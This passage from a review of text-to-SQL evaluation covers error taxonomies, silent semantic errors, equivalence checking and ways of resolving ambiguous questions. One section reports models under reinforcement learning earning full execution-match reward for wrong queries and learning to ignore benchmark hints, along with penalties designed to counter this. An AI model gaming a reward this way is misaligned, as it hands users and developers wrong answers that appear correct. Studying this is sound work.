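Developers who want to improve a system often care more about what caused an error. *PV-SQL* (2026) separates failures in which the model misread the database, misread the question, or understood both but wrote faulty SQL. The third kind made up 33.9% of failures on BIRD, according to a GPT-4o judge that agreed with manual checks in 88 of 100 cases. The remedy depends on the cause. A model that misreads the database may need to look at some stored values before writing the query, while a model that drops part of a question it understood may need a check on its finished query. *MCI-SQL* (2026) instead assigns each error to the earliest stage of the system that caused it. It found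 that most errors arose at the stage that writes the SQL, mainly because the model had misunderstood the business logic.

*TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) sorts errors by who or what can reveal them. The database engine reports syntax errors, but finding a semantic error requires a reference answer or human judgement. The paper's example is a request for the "top product" that a model answers with `LIMIT 1`, which returns a single row even if two products tie for first. This classification is the simplest of the schemes and probably the most useful to an overseer deciding where to put human effort.

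### Which errors current models make

The mix of errors has changed. *NL2SQL-BUGs*, which used systems from 2024 and earlier, found that wrong columns and tables were the most common errors. Shen and colleagues likewise found that about 40% of semantic errors were in the columns or calculations that a query returned. Newer models seem to get these right more often, and more of their mistakes are in the filters, the conditions that decide which rows are included.

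*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count. It covers queries written by four specialist models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, all of which gave a different result from the reference query on at least one of many test databases. An AI reviewer judged that 288 of these queries answered the question wrongly and gave each a single error type. Of those 288, 65 returned the right result on the one database that comes with the benchmark, so an ordinary execution match would have counted them as correct.

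| Error type | All cases | Cases with the right result on the benchmark's own database |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | 129 | 24 |
| Wrong join | 44 | 3 |
| Wrong aggregate | 31 | 4 |
| Wrong grouping | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong set operation | 26 | 4 |
| Wrong order or limit | 19 | 0 |
| Wrong projection | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 288 | 65 |

Projection is the choice of columns to return. Set operations combine the results of two queries, for example by keeping only the rows that appear in both. Filters account for 45% of the errors. Grouping errors are much rarer, but 24 of the 30 gave the right result on the benchmark's own database. Many of these hidden errors came from grouping by name instead of by a unique identifier. If the shop's manager asks for each customer's total, `GROUP BY name` and `GROUP BY customers.id` give the same totals until two customers with the same name have placed orders. The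 reviewer, a version of GPT-5.6, assigned the error types and human experts did not check them, so the counts are approximate, especially the smaller ones.

Wrong filters were also the most common main error in *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark in which models need to draw on company documents, accounting for 54.6% of 982 failures by Qwen 3.6 Max. Models often wrote valid SQL for the wrong reporting period or organisational unit. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) examined 30 questions that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all got wrong. Most of these failures came from filters and the choice of tables and columns, whereas the strong models' advantage over weaker ones was in aggregation and query logic.

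Together these studies suggest that better models make fewer mistakes in query structure, and that their remaining mistakes are about what the user or the organisation meant. But the studies used different databases and questions, which may explain some of the change. Shen and colleagues compared two models within the same systems and found that replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o cut semantic errors by 49% to 80%. In one of the systems, however, one error rose from 15 cases to 22 on BIRD. The model used `=` to compare a column with a list of values, and SQLite silently compared it with only the first. The types of error also vary with the SQL dialect. In *UniQL* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures on some database systems came mostly from functions and data types specific to those systems, while on Drill the largest share came from the logic of the query.

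Errors in queries written for a working scientific database follow a similar pattern. ALeRCE, a Chilean-led service that classifies alerts from sky surveys, has a database of 25 tables and 304 columns. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026) collected 110 questions, most from ten astronomers, and tested 13 models on 52 of them. If a query failed to run, the system gave the model one chance to correct it, with a prompt suited to the type of failure.

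With Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models in the test, most execution failures were timeouts, where the query exceeded the two-minute limit. This can happen when the model leaves out a condition that would have limited the data to a manageable amount. The correction step fixed every other kind of execution failure except one undefined column. It did not fix semantic errors, because a query that runs does not trigger it.

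Estévez and colleagues scored rows and columns separately. On simple questions, Opus 4.6 returned exactly the right rows 97% of the time and all the required columns 94% of the time. On medium questions, it got the rows right only 44% of the time and the columns 72%. They attribute this gap to the difficulty of selecting rows, which requires every join and filter to be correct, whereas a model can choose columns by matching words in the question to names in the database. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which allowed extra columns but not extra rows. On hard questions, the model did better on rows (59%) than on columns (49%). There were only ten medium and ten hard questions, so a few questions could account for this reversal.

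### Using the categories to check a query

An overseer can use the categories as a checklist. Someone reviewing the query for total sales can check whether it returns the right column, reads the right tables, joins them correctly and includes every filter. With current models, the filters deserve the most time. The categories also suggest what to put in test data. A customer with no orders exposes a wrong join type, an item priced at exactly 40 exposes `>` in place of `>=`, and a second Ana exposes grouping by name.

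Software can apply such a list too. *DexterSQL* (2026) describes a system that groups a model's recurring mistakes and writes a rule for each group, giving the faulty pattern, the correct pattern and the fix. It finds the mistakes by comparing the model's queries with reference queries, and discards any that are specific to one database so that the rules can be reused on others. This excludes the rules the shop most needs, such as "sales do not include cancelled orders".

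Most error labels describe how a wrong query differs from a correct one, so assigning them requires knowing the correct one. The annotators for *NL2SQL-BUGs* had verified reference queries and a diagram of each database. Even so, their agreement on error types was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An overseer usually has only the question and the model's query, which is enough to notice a value that never occurs in its column or a query that compares speeds stored as text. But they can't tell that a condition is missing without working out which conditions the query should contain.

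An omitted condition is generally harder to spot than a wrong one. A reader who sees `price > 40` can compare it with "at least 40" in the question. If the condition is absent, the reader has to go through the question phrase by phrase and look for a counterpart to each in the query. Even this won't reveal a condition that the question only implies. To object to `SELECT SUM(price) FROM items`, the reader has to know that the shop keeps cancelled orders in its tables and that the manager doesn't count them as sales. The result gives little help, because a missing filter usually lets in extra rows instead of returning an empty table.

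All six language models tested for *NL2SQL-BUGs* were better at identifying a missing explicit condition than a mismatched one, perhaps because they compare the question with the query systematically. But none of them identified more than about one in seven missing implied conditions.

The categories also overlap. The query for total sales lacks both a table and a condition, and the model could not have added the condition without the table. A label can also depend on which correct query the annotator has in mind. Compared with the correct query in the table of examples, `SELECT AVG(price) FROM items` uses the wrong aggregate. Compared with another correct query, which adds up each order in a subquery and then averages the totals, it is missing a subquery.

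Researchers classify errors differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* allows several labels per query, while *EntSQL* assigns a single main one. One of the categories in *SQLoom* (2026), "semantic error", covers misread questions, wrong aggregates and missing conditions. Filter errors are the most common type, or close to it, whether researchers allow one label per query or several, so this finding is more reliable than most.

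## Wrong queries that run without any error

A database engine rejects broken syntax and misspelt names because it parses each query and looks up every table and column before running it. *SafeQL* (2026) illustrates two other common failures: a query that uses columns from a table it never joined, and one that calls a date function the database does not support.

The engine cannot check meaning in this way because it never receives the question. The earlier query that counted the shop's items instead of its orders is valid SQL, and it would be correct if the manager had asked how many items customers have ordered. Almost any valid query correctly answers some question, so an engine that refused it would fail people who meant to ask that question. *NL2SQL-BUGs*, a collection built by Liu and colleagues, includes an example in which one keyword reverses the answer. The question was which students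 have no friends, but the query used `INTERSECT` instead of `EXCEPT` and returned the students who have friends.

### How many wrong queries get past the engine

Nearly all wrong text-to-SQL queries run without any error. When Liu and colleagues examined the output of CodeS, an older text-to-SQL model, 168 of its 170 wrong queries on Spider and 658 of its 667 wrong queries on BIRD were semantic errors. The database engine could have rejected only the other 11. In a 2026 pilot, Hong and colleagues found that about 3% of wrong queries raised a warning. Many text-to-SQL systems send the engine's error messages back to the model so that it can repair its query, but the other 97% produced no message to send.

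Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, reproduce counts for four systems that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same BIRD questions:

| System | Accuracy on queries that ran | Wrong queries | Wrong queries that ran | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 39.49% | 989 | 835 | 84% |
| Plain prompt | 59.07% | 684 | 589 | 86% |
| MAC-SQL | 60.04% | 631 | 601 | 95% |
| CHESS | 67.91% | 497 | 490 | 99% |

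When systems were more accurate, a larger share of their wrong queries ran without an error. Error messages therefore seem to become less useful to an overseer as systems improve.

Some of these queries return an odd result that suggests a mistake. The rest are silent errors, which return a plausible result without any warning. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a query meant to count the women among clients who had opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. The right answer was 26. The model's query returned 0, because it spelt the branch name differently from the database and looked for the gender "Female" where the database had "F". A count of 0 would make most people suspicious. But correcting both values gives 23, which is still wrong because the query also matched client numbers to account numbers. Someone who fixed the two obvious mistakes could easily accept 23.

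Gong and colleagues tested automatic warning signs of this sort. One is a condition that no row satisfies, and another is an abnormal result. These two signs flagged 47% and 37% of the semantic errors in DIN-SQL's queries. In CHESS's queries they flagged only 11% and 13%, although most of the warnings were correct. CHESS, the stronger system, made fewer of the mistakes that produce an empty or strange result, so a reviewer who relies on odd-looking results would miss most of its remaining errors.

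### Right results that depend on the data

A query can also contain a semantic error and still return the right result on the current database. Liu and colleagues include such queries in their definition, since they would return a wrong result on at least one other possible database.

Suppose a shop has a single customer, Ada. Her order 1 has items priced at 10 and 30, and her order 2 has one item priced at 20. The owner asks what Ada spends on an average order. The right query averages the order totals, 40 and 20, and returns 30. A query with the same mistake as the earlier one for Ana averages the item prices, 10, 30 and 20, and returns 20. Now take away the item priced at 10, so that each order has one item:

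| Ada's orders | Average of order totals | Average of item prices |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1: 10 and 30. Order 2: 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Order 1: 30. Order 2: 20 | 25 | 25 |

With the second set of data, the query's fault doesn't affect the result. An owner who worked out the answer by hand would also get 25 and approve the query. If the owner then saved it for a monthly report, the report would be correct until Ada bought two things at once.

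If Ada has spent a total of T on k orders containing n items, the right query returns T/k and the wrong one returns T/n. The two agree only when n equals k, which means one item per order. If a shop sells mostly single items, the wrong query will therefore return the right answer for most customers in its database.

### Searching for data that exposes a fault

If two queries are not equivalent, they return different results on at least one database, called a distinguishing database. For Ada's two queries, any database that contains a two-item order with nonzero prices is an example. Researchers have developed several ways to search for a distinguishing database, and each allows a different conclusion when the search finds nothing.

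Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generate many random databases and keep a small selection. They make "neighbour" queries by changing one detail of the reference query, such as a comparison, a number or a column, or by dropping part of it. If the reference condition is `price >= 40`, its neighbours include `price > 40` and `price >= 39`. An item priced at exactly 40 distinguishes the first neighbour from the reference, and one priced at 39 distinguishes the second. To make such borderline rows common, they add the numbers and words in the reference query, and values close to them, to the random data. They keep a database only if the reference and some neighbour return different results on it but the same results on every database already kept.

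The procedure for Spider used 1,000 randomly generated databases for each set of tables and took about a week on 16 processors. About 5% of the neighbours went undetected with a single database, and less than 1% with all 1,000. Some of the neighbours still undetected were equivalent to the reference. For example, `COUNT(*) > 1` and `COUNT(*) != 1` always agree for groups that contain at least one row.

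These suites can also be used to measure how often a single database misses a difference between two queries. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues made 832 small edits to Spider's reference queries, each of which changed the result on at least one database in the suite. On Spider's own databases, 7.0% of the edits left the result unchanged. They also found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries returned identical results on Spider's own databases. In the three-table shop used earlier, "How many customers are there?" and "How many shipped orders are there?" would be such a pair, since both answers are 3. Only 3 of the 688 pairs still had matching results on every database in the suite.

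If two queries return different results on a database in the suite, anyone can run both on that database to confirm that they are not equivalent. Queries that match on every database in the suite may still give different results on data it lacks. Zhong and colleagues therefore describe the share of queries that pass as an upper bound on the share that are equivalent to their reference queries.

*VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares two queries using algebra instead of random data. The program takes the queries, the layout of the tables and a limit of N rows per table. It treats every cell as an unknown and writes a formula that is true when the two queries return different results. A standard solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they form a distinguishing database. If it proves that none exist, the two queries return the same result on every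 database with at most N rows in each table.

With a limit of one row, Ada can have only one item, at some price x. Both of her queries return x, so the solver proves them equivalent up to one row. With a limit of two, one order can contain items priced x and y. The right query then returns x + y, while the wrong one returns half of that, so the solver can use prices such as 10 and 30 to show that the queries differ.

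With any limit on table size, the check will miss some differences between queries. Suppose one query lists customers with more than five orders and another lists those with more than six. If no table can have more than five rows, both lists are always empty and the check finds no difference, even though the queries would give different results for a customer with exactly six orders. Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because whether two SQL queries are equivalent is undecidable in general, so no program can answer correctly for every pair.

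The solver also needs the rules that the data must obey, such as that no two customers share an `id`. Without them, it might distinguish two queries using a database that could never exist. He and colleagues tested their program on 24,455 pairs of queries, most from the programming-practice site LeetCode. It proved or disproved bounded equivalence for 77% of the pairs, while the best earlier program of this type settled fewer than 2%.

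*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to score text-to-SQL systems more strictly. It extends VeriEQL to handle more text and date functions, which raised the share of BIRD query pairs that could be analysed from about 85% to 95%. SpotIt starts with one row per table and works up to five. When the solver finds a database on which the two queries differ, SpotIt runs both queries on it in a real engine to confirm the difference. The engine did not confirm about 4% to 7% of the differences the solver found.

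SpotIt checked queries from ten systems that had already passed BIRD's execution match. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The leading system fell from 71.32% to 58.80% and dropped to third place. When SpotIt found a difference, it took less than four seconds on average. For the leading system, raising the row limit from one to two exposed many more differences, while going beyond three added little. Many of the faults that BIRD's databases miss are therefore like Ada's, and a few well-chosen rows would reveal them.

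SpotIt passes a query if the solver proves it equivalent to the reference up to five rows, but also if the solver runs out of time or cannot handle the SQL. This matters more on complex queries. On Spider 2.0, the solver could analyse only 61% of the relevant pairs for one system and 51% for another. A failure from SpotIt shows that the two queries differ, but not whether the model's query or the reference is wrong. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) describes a later version, SpotIt+, that accepts additional rules about an organisation's data. These rules should reduce the number of cases where the queries differ only on an unrealistic database.

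A check can therefore distinguish a wrong query from a right one, as the second premise requires, but only with suitable data and a standard to compare the query with. In all these methods the standard is a second query, which an overseer outside a benchmark usually lacks.

### What execution match rewards in training

Developers who train a text-to-SQL model by reinforcement learning have reference queries, but the standard reward is 1 if the model's query returns the same result as the reference query on one database, and 0 otherwise. If each of Ada's orders in that database has only one item, a model that wrongly averages her item prices still earns the full reward.

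Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens. In a pilot run for ReViSQL, they trained Kimi-K2.6 for 300 steps and used VeriEQL to check the queries that had earned a reward. On average, 32.8% were not equivalent to the reference query. The rate varied between 28.8% and 38.4% and did not fall as the model improved. One of their examples, which averaged item prices for a customer whose orders each contained a single item, has the same fault as Ada's query.

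Thinking Machines concludes that the reward "reinforced the wrong query" nearly one time in three. This somewhat overstates the measurement, which shows only that the model's query and the reference query return different results on some small database. Stricter tests also reject queries because the reference is faulty or because the data that distinguish the two queries are unrealistic. Even so, the result shows that the usual reward often accepts a query that differs in meaning from the reference.

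Nair and colleagues set out in mathematical form why training cannot fix such faults. For a reward R and a type of error e, they define the reward's sensitivity as

RES(R, e) = | E[R | the query contains e] − E[R | the query does not contain e] |

where E is the average. If the sensitivity is zero, queries with the error earn as much on average as queries without it, so training has no systematic tendency to remove the error. They illustrated this with a simulation that had no language model, only two error rates that training could adjust. When faulty joins never changed the result, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps, while the rate of faulty conditions, which usually did change the result, fell to 0.4%. Adding a penalty for detected errors brought the faulty joins down quickly, even when the detector was often wrong. Their definition also covers harmless faults, such as an unnecessary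 join that slows a query down but never changes its answer.

Zhu and colleagues added a penalty of this kind to ReViSQL, with VeriEQL as the detector:

| Result on the example database | VeriEQL's finding | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference | Not needed | 0 |
| Matches | Equivalent up to the limit, or no verdict | 1 |
| Matches | Not equivalent | 0.8 |

They explain that they reduced the reward instead of removing it because VeriEQL can time out or fail on SQL it does not support. But the model already keeps the full reward in those cases. The solver's false finds, which Klopfenstein and colleagues observed in their extended version, are perhaps a better reason for caution.

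A penalty of 0.2 can have a large effect, because many training methods compare each query with the others the model wrote for the same question. In GRPO, a widely used method, a query's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose each of Ada's orders has one item, and the model writes 16 queries about her, of which eight are right and eight wrongly average the item prices. Under plain execution match, all 16 earn 1, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. With the penalty, the right queries score +1 and the others −1.

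The effect is weaker when some queries fail outright. If four of the 16 are right, four average the item prices and eight return a wrong result, the scores are about +1.2, +0.8 and −1.0. Training would still encourage the model to average item prices, only less than it encourages the right query. (ReViSQL uses a related method called CISPO, so these scores are just an illustration.)

Zhu and colleagues also found that a model rewarded only for results can ignore the hints that come with BIRD's questions. For a question about what percentage of a group of recipes was sodium-free, the hint defined sodium-free as `sodium = 0`, but the model wrote `sodium < 5`. If no recipe in the database has a sodium value between 0 and 5, both conditions give the same percentage and earn the same reward. Of the 33 failures the researchers examined by hand, 8 came from ignoring a hint.

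The remedy was to make the model write two extra pieces of text. In a requirement block, it turns each hint into a specific condition that the query must meet, such as `sodium = 0`. In a verification block just before the final answer, it checks the query against each hint. The model loses 0.1 of its reward if it does not comply. After this change, only 1 of 23 failures came from ignoring a hint. The drop is large, but the numbers are small and come from a pilot.

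Like the written definitions discussed earlier, a requirement block could help a reviewer spot a mismatch if the model read the hint correctly. According to Thinking Machines, scoring uses fixed rules, with no model judging the text. This takes little compute, but the rules probably can't detect whether the model misread a hint.

Together, the two changes raised ReViSQL's single-sample accuracy from 88.55% to 91.37% on the BIRD questions with corrected reference queries, removing about a quarter of its errors. VeriEQL accounted for less than 0.1% of the training cost. But these scores come from execution match on BIRD's own databases, so they don't measure how many of the queries counted as correct would fail on other data.

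## Questions that several different queries could answer

A reviewer can judge a query only if the question has a definite meaning, and many questions do not. A question is ambiguous if it has more than one valid interpretation, each with its own query.

Suppose the shop's manager asks in May 2027, "Who were our top customers last year?" The top customers could be those who spent the most or those who placed the most orders. Last year could be the calendar year 2026 or the financial year from April 2026 to March 2027. If two customers tie for the last place on the list, the query could keep both or cut one. Two options for each of the three choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 queries. Here is one of them, for a list of two customers:

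```sql
SELECT customers.name
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id
WHERE orders.placed_on BETWEEN '2026-01-01' AND '2026-12-31'
GROUP BY customers.id, customers.name
ORDER BY SUM(items.price) DESC, customers.name
LIMIT 2;
```

This query ranks customers by revenue in the calendar year and breaks ties alphabetically. To rank them by number of orders, the model would replace `SUM(items.price)` with `COUNT(DISTINCT orders.id)`. To cover the financial year instead, it would change the two dates. To include any customers tied with the second in PostgreSQL, it would sort by revenue alone and end with `FETCH FIRST 2 ROWS WITH TIES`.

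Suppose the shop now has a fourth customer, Dan, no cancelled orders, and these totals:

| Customer | Revenue, calendar year | Orders, calendar year | Revenue, financial year | Orders, financial year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 900 | 4 | 700 | 3 |
| Ben | 600 | 9 | 800 | 8 |
| Chloe | 500 | 6 | 500 | 6 |
| Dan | 300 | 6 | 200 | 5 |

The eight queries return:

| Ranked by | Year | Ties kept | Ties cut |
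|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Calendar | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Revenue | Financial | Ben, Ana | Ben, Ana |
| Orders | Calendar | Ben, Chloe, Dan | Ben, Chloe |
| Orders | Financial | Ben, Chloe | Ben, Chloe |

Each query is a reasonable answer to the manager's question as worded. But if the manager meant revenue, a list that includes Chloe and omits Ana is wrong, and a reviewer could not tell why from the question.

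### Vagueness, missing knowledge and model error

Ambiguity is easy to confuse with three other problems that need different remedies. One is vagueness, where the possible meanings form a continuous range, so no one could list them all. In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "high transaction amount", which could start at any figure. The manager's question is vague as well as ambiguous, because it leaves open how many customers count as "top".

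A question can also seem ambiguous because the model lacks domain knowledge. If the shop has a written policy that its year starts in April, "last year" has one correct meaning there. The model needs to read the policy, and asking the manager would waste their time. The shop's rule that cancelled orders don't count as sales is the same kind of knowledge.

The third is model error, where the query fits no reasonable reading of the question. If someone asks about "last year" in May 2027, a query for 2025 would be an error.

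A reviewer who sees an unexpected query may not know which of these has happened. The distinction also matters for benchmarks, because the reference query for an ambiguous question is only one of several correct answers.

### Ambiguity of intent and of implementation

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which models can ask a simulated user for clarification, separates ambiguity of intent from ambiguity of implementation. Intent is ambiguous when the wording leaves open what the person wants. The paper's examples include "top customers" and "Get orders for customers from 2020", which could refer to orders placed in 2020 or to customers who joined then. Implementation is ambiguous when the aim is clear but the SQL still needs a detail, such as how many decimal places to show or whether to list customers who have no orders.

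Under this scheme, the manager's question has two ambiguities of intent (the measure and the year) and one of implementation (how to handle ties). Huo and colleagues consider implementation details less disruptive, but these details can still matter. The treatment of ties determines whether Dan is on the list, and the manager may be sending gifts to everyone on it.

Researchers disagree about how to treat ties. Chen, Song and Li count a query for the top product as a semantic error if it leaves out a product that tied for first. Hu and colleagues treat ties as a convention that an organisation sets once, like a user preference, because otherwise almost every question about a maximum would be ambiguous. This second approach seems the most practical, because a standing rule to keep ties would cut the manager's eight queries to four and give reviewers a written rule to check against.

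To build *BIRD-INTERACT*, annotators removed details from clear questions, or removed definitions from the documents that came with the database. Every gap therefore has a known answer, which a simulated user gives if the model asks about it. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the 600 tasks in a fixed conversation format and 17.00% when it could plan its own steps, though a task counted as complete only if the model also answered a follow-up request. Newer models would probably do better.

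Huo and colleagues examined 50 failed cases and found that over 80% came from ambiguities the model had not fully resolved. Tasks averaged about four ambiguities, but models asked for clarification only about once per task. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the clarifications that two other models had obtained, its success rate improved significantly, which suggests that its main weakness was asking for clarification rather than writing SQL.

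### Counting only differences in the results

Some interpretations of a question differ in wording but lead to the same answer. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a question ambiguous only if at least two valid interpretations return different results on the actual data. The paper's system, Adversarial Intent Resolution (AIR), is based on this definition.

AIR first prompts a language model for the most likely interpretation of a request. A second prompt shows the model that interpretation and asks for a different one that the wording also supports. This repeats until the model finds no more or has reached five. AIR then turns each interpretation into SQL, runs it, and discards any that duplicates another's result. If more than one remains, it shows the user what each would return and asks them to choose, so they don't need to read any SQL. For the request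 "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", AIR found that the price could apply to both or only to the wellness programs. One interpretation returned two results and the other returned six.

The manager's eight queries produce only three sets of names: Ana and Ben; Ben and Chloe; and Ben, Chloe and Dan. If the manager chooses Ana and Ben, AIR does not need a follow-up question about the year, because both revenue lists contain the same two people.

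This works for a single answer but can fail if the data change. Suppose the shop finds a forgotten order that Chloe placed in January 2026 for a single item priced at 200. Her calendar-year revenue rises to 700, ahead of Ben's, so the calendar-year list becomes Ana and Chloe. The financial-year list is still Ben and Ana. If the manager meant the financial year but saved the calendar-year query for a regular report, the report would now be wrong, and AIR would never have asked which year the manager meant. The added order is also Chloe's seventh, which breaks her tie with Dan, so the treatment of ties no longer affects any of the lists.

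One remedy would be to store the discarded queries and rerun them whenever the report runs, alerting the manager if their results begin to differ. Another would be to compare interpretations on data built to distinguish them, but almost all of them would differ on such data, so the system would have to ask about nearly everything. The definition in AIR is therefore better suited to one-off questions than to saved queries.

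Yin and colleagues tested AIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous questions from the AMBROSIA benchmark. They compared AIR with IntentRL, a model trained on AMBROSIA to write five queries for every question. In the results below, both systems had the full database as context. Recall is the share of the correct results that a system found, and precision is the share of its results that were correct, with partial credit in both cases.

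| Measure | AIR | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81.8% | 85.4% |
| Precision | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Questions with more results than the reference set | 33.0% | 76.4% |
| Questions with exactly the right set of results | 49.1% | 20.2% |

AIR also did better on recall and precision when the systems saw only the names of tables and columns. But even with the full database, it returned exactly the right set of results for only about half the questions. It took about 40 seconds per question, though Yin and colleagues had not optimised it for speed.

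### Choosing the most informative question

When several interpretations remain, a system can choose its questions by how much uncertainty each is likely to remove. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, represent an ambiguous question as a set of candidate queries, each with a probability. They measure the uncertainty with entropy, which in bits is

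H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. Entropy is 0 when one candidate is certain, and 1 bit when two are equally likely.

Suppose a model narrows the manager's question down to three interpretations:

| Interpretation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Most orders, calendar year | 0.5 |
| Most revenue, calendar year | 0.25 |
| Most revenue, financial year | 0.25 |

The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The system could ask, "Do you mean orders or revenue?" The manager is equally likely to give either answer. If they say orders, no uncertainty remains. If they say revenue, two equally likely interpretations remain, or 1 bit. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

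The system could instead ask, "Do you mean the calendar year or the financial year?" There is a 0.25 chance that the manager says the financial year, which leaves only one interpretation. If they say the calendar year, the two remaining interpretations have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, with an entropy of about 0.92 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is 0.75 × 0.92, or about 0.69 bits, for a gain of about 0.81 bits. The system should therefore ask about orders or revenue first.

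The calculation is reliable only if the list of candidates includes the intended query. If the manager wanted the most orders in the financial year, and no candidate used the financial year, the system would stop asking questions after the answer "orders" and return the wrong query. Expected information gain also doesn't account for how serious each mistake would be.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 290 questions from the *Spider* benchmark for which the model gave its top candidate a probability below 0.7. Accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 70.1% when the system picked its clarification questions at random. On Spider 2.0, adding the method to four existing systems raised their accuracy by about three percentage points each. Without the method, those systems had no user to ask, so the gain may come mostly from having a user's answers at all.

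A low probability can also mean that the model can't write the query correctly. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the question asks for employees who joined "in sales", but one of the four candidates includes people in marketing. Including them is better described as a model error than as an interpretation of the question. Asking the user about it would make them correct the model's mistake as if their own wording had been unclear.

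### Separate choices and sliders

Another approach is to show all the choices at once. *ARCS* is a benchmark of 311 tasks based on 101 questions about six databases, five from BIRD and one from Spider 2.0. Hu and colleagues looked for ambiguities that arose naturally in the unmodified databases. One question asks for the total revenue for each nation in 1995. Revenue could be before or after discounts, and could include or exclude returned items. The nation could be the customer's or the supplier's, and four different dates could place a sale in 1995. Together these allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 interpretations.

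Hu and colleagues propose that a system ask a separate multiple-choice question about each ambiguity. This example needs four short questions instead of a list of 32 sentences. The user sets a threshold with a slider for vague words such as "tall". They can also dismiss a question that doesn't apply, or change a selection and see the new result.

They compared this design with two others, using OpenAI's o4-mini and a simulated user. They estimated effort from how much text the user had to read and write.

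| Method | Accuracy | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 43.73% | 34 |
| List of complete interpretations | 28.94% | 39 |
| Separate choices and sliders | 42.44% | 18 |

Separate choices were about as accurate as a conversation and took roughly half the effort. In one study, eight people who regularly analyse data also found them less frustrating (2.00 against 2.88 on a seven-point scale). Their confidence in the results was nearly the same with both methods (5.38 and 5.25). The study did not report whether their final answers were correct.

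Models find it harder to identify a question's possible interpretations than to write a query once they know which one is meant. GPT-6 Sol, one of the newest models in the test, wrote a correct query in 74.60% of tasks when it was given the right interpretation, but in only 51.77% when it had to identify the ambiguities and ask about them itself. It found every annotated ambiguity and interpretation in 40.84% of tasks.

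AmbiSQL also uses multiple-choice questions. A language model uses a list of ambiguity types to look for unclear phrases, then rewrites the question using the user's answers. One test question asked how many drivers "born after the end of the Vietnam War" had been "ranked 2". The war's end could mean a date or a year, and the database has both a `position` and a `rank` column. Ding, Lin and Zeng (2025) report in *AMBISQL* that accuracy on 40 questions rose from 42.5% to 92.5%. The system detected ambiguities with 87.2% precision and 89.1% recall.

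This is a large improvement, but the researchers chose the 40 questions to cover their own list of types, and all 40 were ambiguous. The test therefore gives little evidence of how often AmbiSQL would interrupt someone whose question was already clear. The lower scores on *ARCS* probably better indicate how well models find ambiguities that no one has planted or selected in this way.

### The cost of asking too often

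A system that asks about every possible ambiguity will miss few of them but ask many pointless questions. On *ARCS*, GPT-5 at its default setting found all the annotated ambiguities in 59.16% of tasks, more than GPT-6 Sol, but it never listed only those. No model did so in more than 14% of tasks. Some unnecessary questions arose because the model had not looked at the data. In one case, it treated "year" as completely open although the database covered only 2022 and 2023.

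Yin and colleagues argue that missing an ambiguity is worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed one can silently produce a wrong answer while a false alarm adds one exchange. This is true for a single clarifying question, but people who see many of them may start to click the first option without reading it, and the questions would then offer little protection. None of these studies followed users long enough to find out whether this happens.

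AIR can remove some false alarms with little loss of recall. Its model assigns a confidence score to each alternative interpretation, and the system discards those below 0.5. Raising that threshold to 0.75 increased precision from 70.7% to 75.9% and lowered recall by 0.1 points. Discarding every alternative increased precision to 86.2% but lowered recall to 72.2%.

A system can also avoid asking by returning a fuller answer. For the manager's question, it could show revenue and order counts side by side and leave the manager to sort the table. *ARCS* allows this by accepting queries that return additional columns, such as revenue both before and after discounts. This works well when the alternatives fit into a few columns, but a table with 32 versions of revenue would be unreadable.

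### Noticing a choice and making one

Writing a query makes a model specify choices that a prose answer can leave vague. A chat assistant can reply that "your top customers were Ana and Ben" without saying what "top" means. To rank customers in a query, the model has to write `SUM(items.price)` or some other measure, along with exact start and end dates. A manager who can read SQL and wanted them ranked by number of orders can then object.

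But the manager must first notice that the model made a choice. The dates `'2026-01-01'` and `'2026-12-31'` look natural to someone who isn't thinking about the financial year. AIR failed to detect an ambiguity of this kind. When it was asked what experience the best-paid open job required, it selected the column `Minimum_Years` and did not identify `Preferred_Years` as an alternative. Someone who saw only the query would have no reason to suspect that the second column existed.

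Even experts overlook such choices. Hu and colleagues annotated *ARCS* themselves, which took them about 2.5 hours per question. On a second pass, they found errors in over 60% of the questions, including missing ambiguities, missing interpretations and overly vague phrases. A reviewer who takes a minute to check a query will probably overlook more. This is the main reason to have the system list the alternatives, even though its list will be incomplete.

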